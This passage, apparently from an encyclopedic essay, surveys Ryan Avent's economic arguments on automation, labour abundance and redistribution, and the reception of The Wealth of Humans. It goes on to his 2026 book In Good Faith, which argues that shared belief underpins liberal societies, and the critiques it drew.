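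The same reasoning applies to whole countries. Educated people from poor countries become more productive when they move to rich ones, and Avent took this as a sign that their home countries lacked social capital. The evidence is suggestive, but migrants also gain access to better equipment, roads and courts, so it does not show how much of the difference comes from shared norms. Still, neither the migrants nor most of the citizens who benefit from these advantages created them. The Weekly Sift's *Social Capital and Inequality* (2017) connects the book with Thomas Paine, the eighteenth-century pamphleteer, and argues that a fortune like Bill Gates's comes partly from taking a large share of a common inheritance.

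The argument undermines the idea that market pay measures what a person deserves, but it leaves open how to divide the gains. Equal shares do not follow from it, because a founder may have done far more than others to create a firm's culture, and a person who took no part in it may have a weaker claim than one who did.

### Redistribution, basic income and immigration

Avent thought that rich societies would eventually have to give people income that did not depend on their jobs. He was wary of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a first step. A basic income replaces the money people earn, but he told Social Europe that work also gives structure and meaning to their days and shows others that they contribute. He expected governments to move toward guaranteed jobs and wage subsidies over the next few decades.

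Wage subsidies do not fit easily with the rest of his argument. If the government pays $10,000 of a $35,000 wage, the employer pays only $25,000 and has no reason to buy the $30,000 machine. The worker is better off, but productivity growth may suffer. LSE's notice for his September 2016 talk, *The Wealth of Humans*, lists wage subsidies with education and basic income among the remedies that "will no longer work as they once did". Yet when Social Europe asked him a year later what he would do with a free hand, he first proposed larger wage subsidies, then stronger demand and more public investment. He presented these as ways to buy time, which makes the two positions easier to reconcile. Strong demand would also counteract the subsidies' effect on automation, since employers who struggle to find staff have to raise pay and so have more reason to automate.

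He liked the idea of public ownership as well. He compared new knowledge to an oil discovery, which a country might put into a national fund for everyone's benefit. But the country would have to decide who gets a share. If only citizens do, immigrant workers become second-class members of society. If immigrants do too, voters may want to keep them out, which would deny people in poor countries the chance to become more productive by moving. Avent saw this as a conflict between sharing wealth at home and sharing it with the rest of the world. He admitted that he had somewhat given up on resolving it in the book.

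### Reception and later views

Some reviewers read *The Wealth of Humans* as a prediction that robots would take everyone's jobs. VanderMey (2016) wrote in Fortune's *60-Second Book Review* that Avent considered mass displacement "both inevitable and imminent". Avent's publisher, Penguin, had encouraged that reading with a description that says 47% of American employment is at risk of automation, a figure from a study by two Oxford researchers. Avent told Social Europe that the true number would be lower than such forecasts suggested, because jobs change as machines take over some of their tasks.

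In a review for The Economist, Avent's own paper, Giles Wilkes wrote that the book's "insistent return to the problem of abundant human labour" saved it from overreach. The American Conservative's *Our Workless Future* praised the book for bringing together arguments from many books on robots and inequality. Ethics and Culture's review, *The Wealth of Humans*, objected to the book's Keynesian remedies, meaning government spending to raise demand, but found its analysis of work helpful. According to Fox, other readers thought Avent attributed inequality too much to technology and too little to political choices.

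That last criticism has some merit, and Avent came closer to accepting it over time. In 2014 he recommended loosening the rules on who may practice an occupation, noting that the share of American jobs under such rules had risen from about 5% in the 1950s to nearly a third. In 2017 he saw a case for giving workers more bargaining power but worried that unions sometimes win it by shutting other people out. By the time of *Ok Computer*, he regretted his reluctance in the book to turn to organized labor, calling it "intellectual baggage I have since thrown overboard".

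In the same newsletter, Avent wrote that he had tried not to take a side on whether robots were taking the jobs, and added, "Readers, it didn't work." Given another chance, he would have presented the book as being about the problem of abundance. He also defended the Luddites, the English textile workers who destroyed machines in the early nineteenth century. New machines ruined many skilled workers, and living standards grew slowly for about a century. Workers shared fully in the gains only after they won political rights and the right to organize, and governments built schools and safety nets.

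ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) takes a more favorable view of automation. It argues that other writers' reasoning would make tractors and assembly lines suspect too, and that automation is not the main cause of stagnant wages or inequality. Avent's history is consistent with the point about tractors, since he agreed that machines made long-run growth possible. The main disagreement is over how much workers would have gained without unions and government action.

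*Ok Computer* is Avent's latest known article on AI, though he may have written about AI again in unsigned columns. It covers jobs and pay but not catastrophic risk or alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

### What employment figures can test

Avent did not expect mass unemployment, so if unemployment stays low as AI spreads, that would fit his thesis and the view that automation has done workers little harm equally well.

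Counting the layoffs that companies attribute to AI would not settle the question either, because the count depends on the reasons employers choose to give. It also leaves out people firms never hired and people who kept their jobs but lost bargaining power, as the truck drivers in Avent's example would. A slowdown in hiring could reflect AI or weak demand.

His claim about displaced workers needs different evidence. Researchers would have to follow people who lost jobs to AI and compare the wages in their next jobs with those of similar workers who weren't displaced. To test his wider claim about abundant labor, they would need to know whether pay is falling behind in the occupations those people enter, and whether employers there are putting off buying machines because labor is cheap.

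## After The Economist: a new job and a book about belief

When Avent left The Economist in 2023, he told his newsletter's subscribers that he was also leaving journalism, for an opportunity he did not name. This was probably his present job, director of portfolio communications at Select Equity Group. He already had that job when he wrote *About me*, at which point he expected his next book to come out in 2025. His agent, Jonathan Conway, still listed him in that job in June 2026. The firm was founded in 1990, manages more than $40 billion and has over 190 employees, according to *Select Equity Group*, an employer profile on the recruitment site Handshake.

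Avent had started the book before he changed jobs. Yale University Press published it on April 21st 2026 as *In Good Faith* (2026).

### The Bellows

Avent opened The Bellows, his Substack newsletter, with a welcome page on October 22nd 2019 and posted the first essay two weeks later. Unlike his column, the newsletter carried his name, and he wrote about politics in it as much as economics. He published *Ok Computer*, an essay on robots, on November 21st. Over the next few months he wrote about the impeachment of Donald Trump, climate change, and a video of an airline passenger who reclined her seat in front of a man whose own seat did not recline.

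When Avent suspended the newsletter in 2023, he told readers his book would touch on many of the same themes. He revived it in early 2026, after nearly three years, to announce the book and discuss its ideas.

### From company culture to a theory of society

The book grew out of the chapter on company culture in *The Wealth of Humans*. Avent told Lindsey that people in a successful firm share a code for what it means to belong there, and follow it because they want to. He came to think this was true of many groups besides businesses, and that economists had missed it because they explain behavior mainly by incentives. At one stage he planned to call the book *Faith, Society, and What Can Be*.

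Avent told The Overhead Wire that *In Good Faith* turned out to be "something totally different" from the book he had set out to write. It mixes memoir with a history that begins before there were any people, whereas *The Wealth of Humans* presented an idea and the research behind it.

Avent uses "faith" in two senses. Lowercase "faith" is belief that doesn't require evidence. Capitalized "Faith" is a shared story about people's place in the world and why they should behave in a certain way. A Faith can be as large as Christianity or as small as the professional standards of doctors.

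Some of his examples of small-f faith do not fit the definition well. He says that people leave home each day trusting others to obey the law, but they have years of evidence that most others will. Faith matters more where people have to act before there is any evidence. Suppose a run-down school would improve if 50 parents gave up their Saturdays to work on it, but not if only a few did, and each parent is willing to come if the other 49 will. They will all come if they expect a full turnout and all stay at home if they expect to be alone, and either way they will turn out to have been right. Because the incentives are the same in both cases, they don't determine which one happens. Economists' models of such situations often don't explain where the expectations come from, and this is roughly the gap that Avent wants culture to fill.

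### How belief enlarged societies

Avent begins with culture as a store of knowledge. Indigenous cooks added lime or ash to maize, which makes its niacin, an essential vitamin, available to the body. Nobody could have worked this out by reasoning, and putting ash in food looks foolish. People who live mainly on untreated maize can fall ill, but only after some time, so a cook who dropped the custom would not easily have seen the connection. People were therefore better off doing as their elders told them than insisting on a reason.

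Unquestioning imitation preserves useless and harmful customs just as well, so Avent has to explain what favors the good ones. His answer is cultural evolution, in which groups stumble on new practices and the ones that work help a group survive and spread. But a custom can help a group last without being good for its members. Early farming, by Avent's own account, meant back-breaking work and worse food than hunting and gathering, and people kept at it because they had developed beliefs that made sense of the hardship.

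Shared belief also let more people cooperate. Avent credits religion with helping people who had lived in bands of a few dozen to form tribes of hundreds. A larger group makes more discoveries and is less likely to forget them. Forming states required further changes in belief. Avent doubts that clever rulers invented writing to control their subjects, because the subjects first had to accept that it was proper to obey a king and that someone who could read written symbols could say with authority what they meant.

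Avent calls a set of people linked closely enough to exchange culture a "democosm", according to The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical Christian website that reviewed the book. He thinks a global democosm has emerged. It brings more ideas into contact, but it may also weaken the culture that holds each nation together.

The most contentious step in the argument concerns Western Christianity. Under the older morality, people held relatives and outsiders to different rules. Avent argues that Christianity, as it absorbed ideas from other traditions, gradually replaced these with a single code for everyone. Individuals could then join with strangers in guilds, universities and other groups. Avent compares the change to moving from Lincoln Logs, toy logs that fit together in only a few ways, to Lego. Here he builds on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who traces the unusual culture of rich Western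 societies to changes that Christianity set in motion. Avent adds that there may have been other routes to the same result, and that countries need not stay Christian to stay rich.

Timing is a problem for this argument. Christianity was well over a thousand years old before modern science appeared, and it was at least as old in Greece as in England, where industrialization began. Avent can reply that the new morality took centuries to spread and that Christianity developed differently in the West. But then much of the important change must have happened in the Middle Ages, and Jeff Wood, who interviewed Avent for The Overhead Wire, noticed that the book does not discuss that period.

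Once people could belong to many overlapping groups, some of those groups developed values of their own. Avent's main example is the Republic of Letters, the network of scholars who corresponded across Europe in the early modern period. Its members came to believe they should doubt a claim until someone produced evidence, and change their minds when the evidence went against them. Elsewhere, people came to see profit and hard work as good. Avent thinks modern economic growth depended on these values as well as on inventions.

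### The Modern Faith

Avent defines the Modern Faith as "a supreme confidence in correct systems". People who hold it believe that once a country has free markets and democracy, the system will work whether or not individuals behave well.

He blames economics for some of this. Adam Smith and other early economists assumed that people in a market had moral obligations. Around the start of the 20th century, economics became more like physics, and it explained a great deal. It also gave convenient advice, because if markets turn self-interest into good results, people do the right thing by pursuing their own interest. Older moral views restrained people for a while but wore away. Avent objects that a system consists of what people do. A court order, for example, has no effect if officials ignore it and nobody else minds.

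Lindsey illustrated the decline with the economist Milton Friedman's argument that a company's only responsibility is to make profits within the rules. A manager who accepts this may then lobby for easier rules, and later may break them and treat the fines as a cost of doing business. Avent agreed, but said that few people had to read Friedman for this to happen. Some people changed their behavior, and those who saw this revised their idea of what was acceptable.

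An economist might answer that the fines are too low, and higher fines would probably help. But somebody has to set and collect them, and that person may see their duties the same way the manager does. Avent has a fairly strong case here that incentives can do a lot but not everything, because the people who administer them need some reason to do it honestly.

### Liberalism's crisis

In *And we're back*, the post that revived the newsletter, Avent called the present crisis of liberalism the gravest since the first half of the 20th century. That earlier crisis followed a world war and an economic collapse, and many people then lived close to hunger. People in rich countries are now far better off, so he does not think material desperation can be the cause. He blames the "desocialization" of much of the population, which leaves people easy to deceive, and the cynicism of elites who think that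 "only suckers make sacrifices for the greater good".

Avent wants to keep liberalism. He argues that liberal societies are richer, freer and more just than any others in history, in reply to some writers on the right who say that people need to be ruled, or that they find fulfillment only in God, tribe and tradition. He thinks the weakness of liberal societies is that they leave each person to find a private purpose. This satisfies some people but not enough, since humans evolved to cooperate and have always done so through stories about a common purpose.

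He applies this to practical problems too. When Wood complained that California could not build high-speed rail in a reasonable time when China had built so much, Avent shared the frustration and agreed that practical reforms were needed. But he expected new obstacles to appear unless people came to think it wrong to file endless lawsuits against projects that would help many others. In *The Gated City* he had proposed compensating such opponents or making them bargain with other neighborhoods. He respects *Abundance*, Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's 2025 book on building more of what people need, but similarly thinks people still need a reason to want a future of flying cars and vertical farms.

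### Is the Modern Faith the cause?

Lindsey, who had read the manuscript, doubted that many people hold the Modern Faith. He said that policy elites think about systems and incentives, but that ordinary people don't naturally think so abstractly and instead ask whether they are good spouses, friends and neighbors.

His own explanation is that these relationships have lost much of their practical importance. People once relied on a spouse as a partner in production, on children for support in old age, and on neighbors for protection and help in bad times. Now they buy many of these services or get them from the government. As they spend more time dealing with impersonal systems, they carry those habits into the rest of their lives.

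Avent called this "good pushback". He replied that elites occupy "critical nodes", such as newspapers and media companies, through which other people encounter the values that guide the world. He conceded that the book skims over specific mechanisms and probably "over-represents itself as the monocausal explanation" of what has gone wrong.

The reply explains how a belief held by a few people could affect many, but doesn't show that it did. If elite ideas weakened people's sense of obligation, it should have weakened first among those most exposed to the ideas, such as executives and officials. If Lindsey is right, it should have weakened most where markets and government replaced help from family and neighbors, regardless of what people there had heard about economics. Both explanations could be true, and Avent told Lindsey that he saw their positions as complementary. Measuring how much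 each contributed would require data, and the book has little. The UnPopulist's *Liberal Societies Need Grand Stories About Themselves*, a secular review, complained that Avent ignored "vast troves" of polling and scholarship in favor of generalizations and opinions.

The reviewer was evidently Jonathan Rauch, judging from a reader's comment. Avent had already answered him in *And we're back*, after Rauch wrote "Good grief!" beside Lindsey's call for a spiritual movement. Avent said he would have reacted in much the same way ten years earlier, but he asked how many of today's institutions began as schemes that seemed hopeless, and whether anyone could deny that spiritual awakenings had transformed societies. These are reasonable grounds for not dismissing the idea, but they don't make success likely, since many schemes that seemed hopeless presumably failed.

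The UnPopulist also traces complaints about lost meaning from Plato and Rousseau to speeches by Jimmy Carter in 1979 and Hillary Clinton in 1993. A problem that old does not easily explain a crisis that Avent dates to the past decade. He argues that abundance has made shared purpose more important, which would explain a slow build-up but not why the crisis came when it did.

Matthew Yglesias, whose link had once brought readers to Avent's blog, offered a simpler explanation in *Liberalism and the search for meaning* (Yglesias, 2026). He argued that Trump's victory caused the crisis of American liberalism, and that the victory owed a good deal to party leaders' odd choices of candidates to support in 2016. He thought it "mostly bogus" to blame liberalism for a lack of meaning or community. He wrote before Avent's book came out and was not replying to it. His account fits the timing better,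 but the choices of American party leaders cannot explain why illiberal movements have also grown in other rich democracies.

The UnPopulist's reviewer would first blame schools, churches, media companies and political leaders that have neglected their duties. Avent similarly thinks that people in responsible positions have stopped feeling obliged to do right by others. They disagree more about the remedy. The reviewer leans toward the classical liberal view that supplying meaning is mainly a job for others, while Avent thinks a liberal society has to cultivate some shared meaning to survive.

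### The missing story

Avent admits he does not know what the new story should be. He told Lindsey that it would be "super helpful" if he were a prophet, but that people would have to grope their way toward an answer together. The UnPopulist's reviewer called this a "non-answer" and an anticlimax, but was also relieved that Avent had not proposed any "grand and horrible" new ideas.

The Gospel Coalition's reviewer admired Avent for taking religion seriously without being religious. The two reviewers have very different views of religion, but both found much the same weakness in how Avent moves from diagnosis to prescription. The Gospel Coalition's reviewer thinks Avent cannot explain whether people can recover community and trust, or on what terms, because his account leaves out God.

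Avent grew up in the church but no longer believes in the resurrection, miracles, heaven or hell. When he stopped believing, he assumed the decision affected only him. He later concluded that religious belief gives people a common purpose and an obligation to look after one another, so when people stop believing, a society can lose more than each of them notices. He does not propose a return to Christianity, partly because he does not want people of other beliefs to feel pressured. He thinks awe at the universe and gratitude for being alive are good places to start, but he doubts they will be enough for everyone.

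Avent finds several of the stories other people already offer unsatisfactory. Some in Silicon Valley "very nearly worship technology", he told Wood, and AI has strengthened their hopes of overcoming death and settling the galaxy. Avent likes the idea that technology can improve life but wants human welfare at the center of the story. He also considers ending economic growth to protect the planet a dead end.

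Lindsey suggested a Christianity that openly treated its stories as myth, though he did not think it was really available. He cited the political scientist Robert Putnam, who found that praying together binds communities better than other shared activities do. But many people who pray together think their beliefs are true, and it isn't clear that the effect would survive if they believed only because believing was useful. Someone who keeps promises purely for the good of society has a reason to break one whenever doing so seems harmless. Avent raised a version of this problem himself when he asked Lindsey whether people can take on an obligation to others simply because everyone would be better off if they did. He said he was still thinking about it.
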